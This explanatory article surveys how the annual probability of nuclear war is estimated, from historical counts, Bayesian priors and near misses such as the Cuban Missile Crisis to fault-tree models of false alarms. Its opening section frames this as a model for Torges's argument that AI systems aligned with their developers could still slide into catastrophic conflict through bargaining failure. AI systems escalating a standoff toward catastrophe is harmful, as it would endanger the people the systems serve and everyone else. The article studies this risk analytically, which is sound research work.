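# Annual Nuclear War Probability as a Model for Catastrophic Conflict Between AI Systems

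## Annual probabilities, bargaining failure and why the two are compared

The annual probability of nuclear war is the chance that a nuclear war begins in a given year. Researchers have estimated it from the historical record, from models of how a war would start, and from surveys of specialists and skilled forecasters. Most of that work has nothing to do with artificial intelligence, but some people who worry about conflict between powerful AI systems use the Cold War as a model of how such a conflict might go. If the model is good, the nuclear estimates might also help in judging the risk from AI.

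### Torges's comparison

In March 2021, Stefan Torges briefly made the comparison in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies worst-case outcomes from advanced AI. Torges imagines a standoff between AI systems similar to the one between the United States and the Soviet Union. If the systems handled it badly, the result might be a nuclear war in the best case, and could be far worse with more advanced weapons.

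Torges argues that two AI systems could each serve their developers faithfully and still bring about an outcome that all the developers dread. The argument is aimed at readers who expect the danger to disappear once AI systems are "aligned", meaning that each one tries to do what its developers want, or in fact does it. Torges's example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Both governments were arguably aligned with human values in a broad sense, since both would have seen total nuclear war as a moral catastrophe and would probably have preferred complete surrender. They still came to the brink of nuclear war. Torges makes an exception for two systems that have identical goals and both know it, but thinks this is unlikely when several developers are at work.

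Torges calls this kind of disaster a bargaining failure, an outcome that leaves every party much worse off than an agreement they could have reached. In an example Torges takes from game theory, two friends want to spend an evening together. One prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky, but each would rather hear the other's choice together than their own alone. If both hold out, they end up at separate concerts. The two shared evenings make up the bargaining range, which is the set of agreements that every party prefers to having no deal (or, between armed states, to fighting).

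The definition of bargaining failure excludes a conquest that leaves the winner better off than any deal would have, and a war between parties who had no acceptable deal to find. It also excludes some disasters between machines. Torges mentions autonomous weapons, whose interactions might turn catastrophic without any failed bargain. Torges also gives two reasons to doubt that cleverer systems would always find a deal. The parties may apply different standards of what is acceptable, and they may start from different beliefs about what the other side is hiding.

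The 1962 crisis is decent evidence that two governments can come close to war even when both dread it, but weaker evidence that they would go to war, because the two sides reached a settlement. Torges calls it "conceivable, or even plausible" that the crisis could have ended in thermonuclear war, but gives no probability for either 1962 or AI. An annual probability of nuclear war seems the obvious number to use. If a standoff between nuclear states leads to war in one year out of several hundred, perhaps a standoff between AI systems would do so about as often. Judging that guess requires knowing what the nuclear figure measures.

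### From a forecast over decades to a yearly chance

A committee of the US National Academies, in *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), broke risk into four questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, what the consequences would be, and over what period. People often leave out the period. The engineer Martin Hellman complains in a Stanford course handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, that people ask him for the probability of a nuclear war when they should ask for the probability each year. Even a chance of 0.1 percent a year comes to roughly 10 percent over a century.

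Forecasters usually work over longer periods than a year, so their figures need converting. Let p be the chance of the event in any one year and P the chance that it happens at least once in T years. Suppose that p stays the same from year to year and that one year's luck has no bearing on the next. The chance of getting through one year safely is then 1 − p, and the chance of getting through all T years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself T times. This gives P = 1 − (1 − p)^T, which rearranges to:

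p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 specialists in nuclear policy for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median answer was 5 percent over about 21 years. The 21st root of 0.95 is 0.99756, so the annual probability p is about 0.0024, or 0.24 percent, which is roughly one chance in 410.

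Dividing 5 by 21 gives nearly the same answer, and this shortcut is accurate enough for small probabilities but not for larger ones. Multiplying 1 percent a year by 100 years would make war within a century certain, but Hellman notes that the true figure is about 63 percent. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* makes the same point with air travel. A passenger with a 1-in-100 chance of a long delay on each flight is more likely than not to have at least one long delay over a hundred flights, but this is far from guaranteed.

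Some authors give a rate instead of a probability. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) defines the rate, λ, as the average number of events per year and computes the chance of at least one event in t years as 1 − exp(−λt). A rate of 0.1 a year means a 9.5 percent chance in one year and 63 percent in a decade. When events are as rare as most people take nuclear war to be, the rate and the annual probability are almost equal, and many writers use the terms interchangeably.

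The assumption of a constant p is false. As Baum and colleagues point out, the danger in any year depends on that year's politics and rises when tensions rise. The 0.24 percent is therefore a sort of average over two decades rather than a forecast for any one of those years.

A subtler problem arises when the forecaster is unsure what p is. Someone who thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be zero or 2 percent should give 1 percent for next year. Over a century, the same beliefs imply about 43 percent, whereas a steady 1 percent a year would imply 63 percent. Converting the 43 percent back to a constant yearly chance gives 0.57 percent, little more than half of the forecaster's estimate for next year. A commenter on *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, inferred that many long-range estimates are probably too high, because forecasters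 may have settled on a short-term figure and projected it forward. The distortion grows with the length of the period and the size of the risk, and is usually slight for a forecast as low as 5 percent over 21 years.

### What counts as a nuclear war

The harder problem in comparing estimates is that they refer to different events. Baum and colleagues count any nuclear attack by one state on another. They exclude nuclear terrorism, and also unauthorized and accidental explosions unless these set off a war between states. Williams and colleagues require more than 10 million deaths within five years. A single small weapon fired at an army in the field would meet the Baum definition but fall far short of the Williams threshold. A terrorist nuclear bomb that somehow killed that many people would count only under the Williams definition.

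Other researchers have estimated the likelihood of different events. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, estimated only how often the United States or Russia would launch missiles in response to a false alarm. Williams and colleagues also collected the results of earlier surveys. A few of those results, together with the two estimates already mentioned, show how widely the figures vary.

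| Event | Source of the estimate | Median chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear attack somewhere in the world | 79 security specialists, 2005 | 2.2% |
| US or Russian launch on a false alarm | Barrett and colleagues | 0.9% |
| Use of nuclear weapons in combat | 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | 0.68% |
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people | Williams and colleagues | 0.24% |
| Nuclear weapons cut the human population by a tenth or more by 2050 | 12 nuclear experts, 2022 | 0.12% |

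The top and bottom rows may differ because they describe different events, not because their sources disagree about how dangerous the world is. A single bomb would satisfy the top row, while the bottom row requires the deaths of a tenth of humanity, some 800 million people. The 2005 figure, from a survey by the American senator Richard Lugar, is mostly about terrorism rather than war. Barrett and colleagues report that 79 percent of the respondents expected the attacker to be a terrorist group. The rows also differ in their dates and in who produced them, so the table cannot show how much of the spread comes from the choice of event.

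A cleaner test keeps the forecasters and the date fixed. *Samotsvety Nuclear Risk Update October 2022* (2022), published by a forecasting group eight months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine in the next year at 16 percent. It put the chance that this would happen and nuclear conflict would then spread beyond Ukraine at 1.6 percent, and the chance that a strike on London would follow both at 0.36 percent, allowing up to a year between each step and the next. People might call any of these "the risk of nuclear war", but the first is more than forty times the last.

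Williams and colleagues asked experts how an accidental nuclear explosion before 2030 would change their forecasts of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people. The median expert's forecast did not change. Some experts would have lowered theirs because the shock might push governments to take more care.

Estimates also differ in scope. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) separates forecasts of how a particular crisis will unfold from forecasts of an event that could happen anywhere in the world over a period of years. The first kind gives a conditional probability, the chance of war once a crisis has begun, which can be much larger than the annual probability. If a grave crisis occurs once in fifty years and one in ten ends in war, the annual probability of war is 0.2 percent. Applying the 10 percent to every year would overstate the danger fiftyfold. The same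 mistake is easy to make with AI, where nobody knows how often a standoff would arise.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental use

Nuclear weapons can also go off for quite different reasons, and only some of these look anything like a failed bargain. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three:

- In deliberate use, a state decides to attack on accurate information about its situation. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were deliberate.
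- In inadvertent use, a state wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. Weather, a faulty computer chip and a training tape loaded at the wrong time have all produced false signs of attack, though none has led to a launch.
- In accidental use, safeguards fail and a weapon launches or explodes without any order from the country's leaders. Barrett and colleagues include unauthorized launches here.

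Writers use different labels. Baum and colleagues note that some call a launch on a false alarm "accidental" while others call it "inadvertent". The National Academies committee uses seven classes instead of three. Its "misinformed" class covers launches on a false warning, and accidental and unauthorized war are each a separate class. In the other four, which are preventive, preemptive, escalatory and catalytic war, a government chooses to use nuclear weapons.

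Preemptive war fits the threefold scheme poorly. A government may strike first because it mistakenly fears that the other side is about to attack. The strike is not inadvertent, because the government does not think it is already under attack, but the government is not acting on accurate information either. Such cases matter for the comparison with AI because mutual suspicion is one way bargaining breaks down.

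Brinkmanship, the practice of raising a shared risk of disaster to force the other side to give way, makes the three kinds even harder to separate. Barrett and colleagues observe that it combines elements of all of them, since it means deliberately exploiting the danger of a launch that nobody intends. The last few minutes before such a war would look like an accident or a false alarm, and the weeks before that like a failed bargain. A war set off by a faulty chip when no dispute was in progress would involve no bargaining. The 0.9 percent from Barrett and colleagues includes false alarms in calm periods and leaves out deliberate attacks, so it would be a poor proxy for how often bargaining fails.

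### Two questions about AI and nuclear war

Much of the writing about AI and nuclear weapons is about whether AI makes nuclear war more likely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024), a project with the forecasting platform Metaculus, addresses this question. Williams and colleagues touched on it when they asked respondents about a moratorium on high-risk AI models in the systems that control nuclear forces. The National Academies committee lists advances in AI among the developments quickly changing deterrence. The answer would raise or lower the nuclear estimates themselves.

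Torges's comparison raises the question of whether nuclear war is a good model for conflict between AI systems. This is mostly separate from whether AI makes nuclear war more likely, although an AI standoff of the sort Torges describes could itself end in a nuclear exchange. AI could make nuclear war much more likely by speeding up decisions in Moscow and Washington, but we couldn't infer from this how two AI systems would bargain with each other. The Cold War could also be an excellent guide to AI conflict even if no AI system were ever involved with nuclear weapons. The comparison holds only if AI systems resemble nuclear states in what they know about each other, the promises they can make believable, and the harm they can still do after being hit first.

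## The record since 1945: one nuclear war, several crises and many near misses

The simplest way to estimate the annual probability of nuclear war is to count wars and divide by years. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, which ended soon after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. In *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (2019), the research group Rethink Priorities divided that one war by the 74 years since and got about 1.4 percent a year. The same calculation in 2026 gives 1.2 percent.

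Rethink Priorities gives the figure little weight, mainly because only the United States had nuclear weapons in 1945. Japan could not retaliate in kind, whereas a government considering a nuclear attack on Russia today has to expect one in return. The figure is also an average, so the danger in any one year may be well above or below it.

### Counting years without a war

An obvious fix is to exclude 1945 and count only the years in which both superpowers could retaliate. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, starts the era of nuclear deterrence in 1955 and thinks a slightly different date would not matter. That gives 71 years without a nuclear war by 2026. Dividing zero wars by 71 years gives an annual probability of zero, which can't be right, because the absence of nuclear war so far does not show that it is impossible.

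The usual way out is to start with a prior, meaning a spread of beliefs about the annual probability p before looking at the record. Suppose that every value of p from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at the outset, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If p is the same every year, the chance of 71 years without a war is (1 − p)^71. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this chance and rescales the result so that it adds up to one:

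density of p after 71 quiet years = 72(1 − p)^71

The average of this distribution is 1/73, or about 1.4 percent. The chance that p is greater than some value u is (1 − u)^72, which is 5 percent when u is about 4.1 percent. So someone who began with a uniform prior should now be 95 percent sure that the annual probability is below 4.1 percent.

Getting 1.4 percent twice offers little reassurance, because a uniform prior has the same effect as adding two imaginary years to the record, one with a war and one without. The calculation therefore replaces Hiroshima with an invented war. Other priors amount to adding other imaginary records and give quite different answers.

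| Imaginary record added | Estimate before the 71 years | Estimate after them | 95 percent upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 war in 2 years (uniform prior) | 50% | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| Half a war in 1 year | 50% | 0.69% | 2.7% |
| 1 war in 100 years | 1% | 0.58% | 1.7% |
| 1 war in 1,000 years | 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.28% |

Someone who starts with an estimate of 0.1 percent a year hardly changes it after seeing the record. The record is good evidence against high estimates, since at 10 percent a year the chance of 71 years without nuclear war is only about 1 in 1,800. It does little to distinguish between low estimates, because the chance of the same outcome is 49 percent at 1 percent a year and 93 percent at 0.1 percent, which favors the lower figure by less than two to one. Standoffs between AI systems have no such record, so any estimate of their risk depends entirely on the prior.

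*Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) also dismisses 10 percent a year on these grounds. Ruling out 0.1 percent requires a different kind of evidence. Hellman compares each year to a coin toss in which heads means war. Every toss so far has come up tails, but in 1962 the coin teetered on its edge, and Hellman thinks this should count as evidence too.

### October 1962

On October 16, 1962, President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy and most of his advisers at first favored air strikes followed by an invasion. He kept the discovery out of the newspapers for nearly a week, chose a naval blockade instead, and announced it on October 22. Six days later Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, agreed to remove the missiles. Nobody in Washington knew at the time about some of the worst dangers of the crisis.

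Four Soviet submarines carrying nuclear torpedoes reached the area in the week the blockade began. *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a report by Lewis, Williams and colleagues for the London think tank Chatham House, recounts that the crews could fire these weapons without asking Moscow if depth charges broke open the hull or if they came under fire on the surface. The US Navy planned to use practice depth charges to make submarines surface, and the Americans had told the Soviet government this, but nobody passed it on to the submarine crews.

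On October 27, American destroyers dropped practice charges on one of the submarines, B-59. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow and thought war might already have started. According to a crew member, Savitsky ordered the nuclear torpedo armed. Three senior officers had to agree to a launch. One of them, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded Savitsky to wait for orders, and the submarine surfaced.

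It is uncertain how close this came to a launch. Baum and colleagues cite another account, in which Arkhipov calmed the captain down but the submarine was never close to firing. The captain of a second submarine, B-130, also ordered torpedoes readied, mainly because he feared that the political officer would report him for hesitating. An order to arm a weapon therefore does not prove that the captain meant to use it. Americans learned about the torpedoes only in 2002.

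They also did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. This became public in 1992. On October 28 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff still called an air attack followed by invasion the best course in the long run. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary during the crisis, later said that the invaders "almost surely would have been met by nuclear fire", and that the United States would have had to respond with nuclear weapons.

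The third danger, also on October 27, came from a navigation error. An American U-2 spy plane was collecting air samples near the North Pole when the northern lights made it hard for the pilot, Charles Maultsby, to steer by the stars. He strayed into Soviet airspace, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept him. Two American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles in place of their usual ones flew from Alaska to bring him home. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who has studied nuclear accidents, found that the pilots' self-discipline was the only remaining control on those missiles. Maultsby ran out of fuel and glided clear. Khrushchev later complained to Kennedy that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

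About an hour after Maultsby went astray, a Soviet missile shot down another U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed four days earlier to attack the missile site if this happened, but Kennedy changed his mind, which infuriated the military.

Torges's comparison rests on this crisis. If B-59 or one of the pilots over the Arctic had fired, nuclear weapons would have been used even though Kennedy and Khrushchev were a day away from a deal. So the chance that a crisis ends in nuclear use is greater than the chance that the leaders fail to agree.

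Americans who lived through the crisis gave very different odds, which Hellman has collected. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, put the risk at 1 in 100. Douglas Dillon, another adviser, recalled that the group saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. McNamara feared he might not live to see another Saturday night. Kennedy, according to his speechwriter Theodore Sorensen, thought the odds of war were "somewhere between one out of three and even". People often repeat Kennedy's figure as the chance of nuclear war, as *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) does, but Sorensen's version refers to war without specifying nuclear war.

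None of these people knew about the torpedoes or the battlefield weapons, so perhaps their odds should be higher. But some of them had reasons to exaggerate the danger afterwards, and others had reasons to play it down. Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, allows that Kennedy may have been too pessimistic, but finds it sobering that a president would continue a confrontation while believing the risk was so high.

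Hellman estimates that a crisis like this one has more than a 10 percent chance of becoming a full-scale nuclear war, and considers the submarine incident enough to justify that figure. If the crew member's story is true, Hellman puts the chance that B-59 would use its torpedo at around 25 percent, because one of the two officers in the argument wanted to fire. This seems like weak evidence for a probability, since the story is disputed and one torpedo fired at a destroyer would not yet be a full-scale war.

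Hellman expects a crisis of this gravity about once in sixty years. If each one carries a 10 percent chance of war, the annual risk is 0.17 percent, not much above 0.1 percent. Hellman's preferred figure is "on the order of 1 percent", meaning anything from a third of a percent to 3 percent. Reaching even the bottom of that range would take a 20 percent chance of war in each such crisis, or substantial risk from other sources. At the same crisis rate, Bundy's odds would give less than 0.02 percent a year, and Kennedy's upper figure about 0.8 percent.

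### False alarms and later crises

Most of the other well-known near misses were false alarms. In 1960 an American early-warning system reported a Soviet missile attack with "99.9% certainty". No other system showed an attack, and officers worked out that it had detected the rising moon. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip set off warnings at the US Strategic Air Command, and bomber crews prepared to take off before staff found that other sensors had detected nothing. In September 1983 Soviet satellites indicated incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the Serpukhov-15 command center, decided that the report was wrong and told his superiors so.

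The dangers continued after the Cold War. Lewis and colleagues include two confrontations between India and Pakistan among their cases, in 1999 and in 2001–2002. Bunn describes the fighting between the same two countries in 2025 as the first large-scale air combat between nuclear-armed states, with missile and drone strikes. The strikes reached deeper than any in fifty years. The two governments stopped there, as they had in their other recent crises, so the 2025 fighting is hard to classify. It was a war between nuclear states, but that alone does not show that either was close to using a nuclear weapon.

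The length of the list depends on who compiles it. Lewis and colleagues describe 13 incidents, and the dataset by Baum and colleagues has 60, including World War II itself. Lewis and colleagues leave out the Berlin crisis of 1961, when American and Soviet tanks faced each other across a checkpoint, because they attribute it to deliberate hedging rather than misunderstanding. Hellman and Bunn count it among the dangerous moments.

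### Luck or safeguards

Lewis and colleagues conclude that the world has been lucky and that individuals have several times prevented disaster, often by disobeying the rules they were supposed to follow. Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote the report, argues in *The unbearable lightness of luck* that overconfidence in people's ability to control nuclear weapons is itself dangerous. Sagan stresses that accidents and false alarms could lead to a war that deterrence would not prevent.

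The French analyst Bruno Tertrais (2017) argues instead, in *"On the Brink"—Really?*, that no incident since World War II has come close to nuclear war, and that this record is a sign that the safeguards work. The historian Francis Gavin (2020) suggests in *How Dangerous?* that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since 1962.

Some incidents support either interpretation. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of its two hydrogen bombs completed three of its four arming steps as it fell. According to a declassified report, a single low-voltage switch prevented a catastrophe. The accident can be taken as an alarming sign of how close the bomb came to detonating or as reassuring evidence that the last safeguard worked. A writer for Arms Control Wonk (2019), a blog about nuclear policy, asks how luck could account for so many serious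 accidents without a nuclear explosion.

Counting more near misses barely changes the estimated annual probability of war. Suppose there have been N near misses in 71 years, each with the same unknown chance of ending in war, and none did. With a uniform prior, the estimated chance of war per near miss is 1/(N + 2). Near misses happen N/71 times a year, so the annual probability of war is N/71 × 1/(N + 2). This is 1.2 percent if N is 13 and 1.4 percent if N is 60. Each additional incident raises the estimated rate of near misses, but because it ended harmlessly, it also lowers the estimated chance that a near miss leads to war. Near misses can substantially raise or lower the estimate only if there is separate evidence about how close they came to war, so models that multiply near-miss rates by chances of escalation need such evidence.

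Evidence for the luck reading would have to show that the outcome depended on something that could easily have gone the other way, and that no further barrier would have prevented escalation. For example, it would help to know what other Soviet officers would have done in Petrov's place. Tertrais's reading requires evidence that whatever stopped each incident was there by design, would work again, and was backed up by other barriers.

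The false alarms of 1960 and 1980 do quite well on the second test. Rethink Priorities noticed that many close calls end when staff look for other signs of an attack, find none and stand down. That looks like a procedure working, though Rethink Priorities treats it as only very weak evidence. B-59 is harder to interpret this way. Its rule that three officers must agree was a safeguard, but the other three submarines needed only the captain and the political officer to agree, so an officer in Arkhipov's position would have had no veto. However, B-59's political officer may also have helped to calm Savitsky, so a two-man rule might have worked too.

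The safeguards generally look better in calm periods than in crises. Bunn cites Sagan's finding that accidents are more likely during a crisis and more likely to escalate. The officers who traced the 1960 alarm to the moon were not in a confrontation. If the same warning had arrived on October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, they might have been readier to believe it. Even many false alarms that ended well in peacetime are therefore weak evidence about how one would end in a crisis, and there have been few crises to learn from.

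Both sides also work from a partial record. Lewis and colleagues warn that their cases may be a full list or "only the visible part of a much larger iceberg". Governments classify the relevant documents, and the people responsible for mistakes have little reason to talk about them. The United States and Britain look accident-prone partly because they disclose more than other nuclear states. The political scientist Andrew Bennett suggests that a better list of close calls could set a lower bound on the risk. That would require some agreement on how close each incident came to nuclear war, and Baum and colleagues declined to score their 60 incidents because experts disagree about this.

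### Looking back from a world that survived

Another reason to distrust a clean record is that people can study history only if some of them survive. If nuclear war always killed everyone, anyone looking back would find no nuclear war in the past, however dangerous that past had been. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, worked out how large the effect could be. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe happens in some period, and let Q be the chance that humanity survives it. Of all the possible histories that still have people in them at the end, the share that contain the catastrophe is:

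PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50 percent and Q is 10 percent, the share is 0.05/0.55, or about 9 percent. Survivors who took that share as the risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5, and the factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues wrote mostly about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. They list nuclear war among the threats to humanity, but add that deep history is generally little use for estimating man-made ones.

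In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the claim that survival biases estimates from the historical record. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* gives a simple version of the objection. In this example, you flip a biased coin hundreds of times, and each time it lands heads, there is some chance that you paint a blue tile red. Across many repetitions, people whose tile stays blue will on average have seen fewer heads than the coin's bias predicts. But anyone who has the full list of flips should estimate the bias by counting heads, and can ignore the tile. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a 2022 post on the same forum, makes the same argument about a planet where the color of the sky is linked to past catastrophes.

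The algebra supports the critics. Let p now be the chance of a catastrophe in any one year. The chance of seeing k catastrophes in N years and surviving them all is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k) × Q^k. Q^k does not contain p, so it does not affect comparisons between values of p. Ćirković and colleagues' general formula has the same form. With 71 years, no wars and a uniform prior, the estimate is still 1/73.

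One way to resist this is to treat survival as a given rather than as something that might not have happened. Each quiet year then has a likelihood of (1 − p)/(1 − p + pQ) instead of 1 − p. If nobody could survive the catastrophe, Q is zero and the fraction is always 1, so the quiet years provide no evidence about p and the estimate returns to the prior.

Nuclear war is unlikely to be that deadly. Rethink Priorities cites a 2008 survey in which experts' answers implied a 0.12 percent annual probability of a nuclear war that kills at least a billion people, and 0.011 percent for one that causes human extinction. These figures give humanity about a 90 percent chance of surviving even a war on that scale. Setting Q to 0.9 raises the estimate from 1.4 percent to 1.5 percent, and setting it to 0.5 raises it to about 2.6 percent. Both changes are small compared with the differences between the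 priors in the table.

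## Models that break a nuclear war into steps

A count of past wars can rule out high estimates of the annual probability of nuclear war, but it is little help in choosing between low ones. Engineers have the same problem with machines that have not yet failed. In the 1970s they developed probabilistic risk assessment for nuclear power plants. This method breaks a disaster into steps, so analysts can count how often the early steps have happened and use related evidence to estimate how likely the later ones are.

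Hellman explains the method with the Concorde, the supersonic airliner. Before July 2000 nobody had died in a Concorde crash, so by a simple count it was safer than any ordinary airliner. The crash that month had four steps. A tire hit runway debris and burst, the burst tire ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the plane down. The first two steps had happened before. Concorde tires failed ten to a hundred times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures pierced a fuel tank. No Concorde had gone through the last two steps, but analysts could have estimated their probabilities from leaks and fires on other aircraft. The chance of a crash is the product of the four probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it. Hellman thinks such an analysis might well have grounded the fleet before the crash.

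Hellman admits that nuclear war fits the method less well. A cooling pump either works or fails, but crises vary in severity, and much depends on how people behave. Evidence about the later steps is also thin, so he suggests looking at how often deterrence failed before nuclear weapons existed, as in 1914, and at war games that ended in nuclear war.

In 1999, at Pristina airport in Kosovo, a British general refused an order from an American superior because he feared it would start a fight with Russian troops. Hellman proposes 50 percent as a first estimate of the chance that someone else in the British general's place would have agreed to the order, since one of the two officers thought it was worth the risk. This estimate is rough because people remember the incident for the disagreement. Picking cases that way will tend to give answers near one half, whatever most officers would do.

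### Hellman's estimates

In a 2008 paper, *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence*, Hellman applied the method to one route to war, a crisis over Cuba. The Stanford handout repeats the calculation in four steps.

| Step | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could start a major crisis over Cuba | 6% a year | Three cases in 50 years |
| A major crisis follows | One third | One of the three cases |
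| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 10% to 50% | Judgment |
| Full-scale nuclear war follows | 10% to 50% | Judgment |

The three triggers were the American missiles deployed in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the later American plan for missile defenses in Eastern Europe. Only the first led to a major crisis. Multiplying 6 percent by one third gives a crisis rate of 2 percent a year. The third step then gives an annual probability of 0.2 to 1 percent for nuclear use, and the fourth gives 0.02 to 0.5 percent for full-scale nuclear war.

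Hellman's 2021 chapter gives the 2008 range for the third step as 1 to 50 percent, which seems to be a mistake. In 2008, Hellman estimated the risk of full-scale war at 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year, and the low end of that range is 2 percent times 10 percent times 10 percent. Using 1 percent for the third step would have made the low end ten times lower. The mistake may come from the statements of Kennedy and his advisers, which ranged from about 1 to 50 percent. Hellman discounted the lowest of these because Bundy and Dillon had not known about the Soviet torpedoes and battlefield weapons.

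The first two steps together give only the rate of crises. There were three triggers in fifty years and one led to a crisis, so the rate is one crisis in fifty years, or 2 percent a year. Finding more triggers would lower the share that led to a crisis and leave the 2 percent unchanged, just as counting more near misses barely changes an estimate based on them. Hellman has since merged the two steps into a single crisis rate, because fewer parameters leave less room for error and unconscious bias.

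Hellman calls the 2008 range a lower bound because it covers only Cuba. However, the 2021 chapter counts 1962 as the only major crisis anywhere in sixty-six years, so a worldwide model would have a slightly lower crisis rate, about 1.5 percent a year. The 2008 range does leave out false alarms in calm periods and small crises that grow, but these omissions make it a lower bound only if the 10 to 50 percent estimate is about right.

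Hellman now prefers to make a first estimate by finding the nearest power of ten instead of breaking a war into steps, and he arrives at 1 percent a year. He considers 10 percent too high, given the historical record. He considers 0.1 percent too low because it would mean that current policies could continue for about a thousand years before the chance of disaster became significant. That period would include roughly fifteen crises like the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis, and he thinks at least one of them would probably end in nuclear war.

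The argument against 0.1 percent has a gap. A steady 0.1 percent a year implies a 63 percent chance of war within a thousand years, so someone could agree with Hellman about the fifteen crises and still accept 0.1 percent. If each crisis had a 4.5 percent chance of ending in war, fifteen crises would carry about a 50 percent chance of at least one war, but the annual probability would be only 0.07 percent.

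The estimate therefore rests on a judgment about how dangerous such crises are and how much risk comes from elsewhere. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, Hellman (2020) reports informally polling about 1,000 people over ten years. Most agreed that 10 percent seemed too high and 0.1 percent too low. This is weak support for his judgment, since asking about those two figures may have steered people toward the middle. The National Academies committee includes the approach in its list of methods but notes that nobody has tested it widely.

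### A fault tree for false alarms

Hellman's chain runs forward from a trigger, while a fault tree starts with the disaster and works backward to the combinations of events that could cause it. Barrett and colleagues built a fault tree for a US or Russian launch in response to a false alarm. The tree joins events with an OR if any one of them would be enough, and with an AND if all of them are necessary.

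The tree follows the American warning procedure, which has three levels. When one sensor system picks up a possible attack, operators hold a Missile Display Conference to investigate. If a second kind of sensor also detects it, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. If the evidence still looks strong, they call a Missile Attack Conference, in which the president decides whether to launch before the missiles arrive. Between 1977 and 1983, the United States had 43 to 255 alarms a year at the first level and none or two a year at the second. Barrett and colleagues know of no American alarm that reached the third. They count one in Russia, in 1995, when a Norwegian scientific rocket looked like an American missile and Russia's leaders decided not to respond. They had to assume that the Russian system works much like the American one.

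They treat false alarms as a Poisson process, meaning that alarms arrive at random, at a constant average rate, and that one alarm has no effect on when the next arrives. This makes the arithmetic easy. An OR adds the rates of different kinds of alarm, and an AND multiplies a rate by the probability of each further condition:

launches per year = sum over all kinds of alarm of (alarms per year × chance of each further step)

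For example, suppose there is one serious alarm a year, one in fifty reaches a president, and a president would launch in one in ten of those cases. The launch rate would then be 0.2 percent a year.

Barrett and colleagues assume that in a crisis, even a first-level alarm can reach a leader if nobody explains it in time. They put the chance that an alarm is still unexplained after w minutes at exp(−w/y), where y is the average time to explain one. Their most likely value for y is 3.5 minutes. If the alarm suggested land-based missiles, an American president would have about 20 minutes to decide, and only 0.3 percent of alarms would still be unexplained by then. If it suggested missiles from a nearby submarine, the president would have about 3 minutes, and 40 percent would still be unexplained. A Russian leader would have almost no time to decide in the submarine case.

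Barrett and colleagues also took the model's crisis rate from Hellman. Their most likely value is 2 percent a year, based on the one crisis in fifty years, and their maximum is 6 percent, based on the three triggers. The minimum is zero, in case such crises can no longer happen. In the model, each crisis lasts between 13 and 30 days, depending on whether the 1962 crisis is timed by the leaders' tension or by the military alerts.

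There is almost no evidence about whether a leader would launch in response to a false alarm. Barrett and colleagues had only one case from calm periods, the Norwegian rocket, and none from crises. They used a uniform prior, which puts the average chance of a launch at one half. The one harmless case lowers that to one third for calm periods, but nothing lowers it for crises. Leaders in the model therefore launch, on average, in response to half of the false alarms that reach them during a crisis. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the weakness of their approach may be most obvious here.

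They drew 10,000 sets of values from these ranges and calculated the annual probability of a launch for each. They did this twice, first assuming that leaders might believe a false alarm at any time, then assuming that they would believe one only in a crisis.

| Annual probability of a launch on a false alarm | Possible at any time | Possible only in crises |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
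| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| 90 percent interval | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

In the first column, the top of the interval is 350 times the bottom. Someone who accepts all the inputs and wants one figure for next year should use the mean of 2 percent, because it averages over everything the model leaves uncertain. The mean is more than twice the median because a few sets of input values give very high risks.

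Barrett and colleagues point out that their median is close to Hellman's 1 percent. This is weaker support than it looks, because Hellman's figure covers nuclear war from every cause, their median covers only false alarms, and both use Hellman's count of crises.

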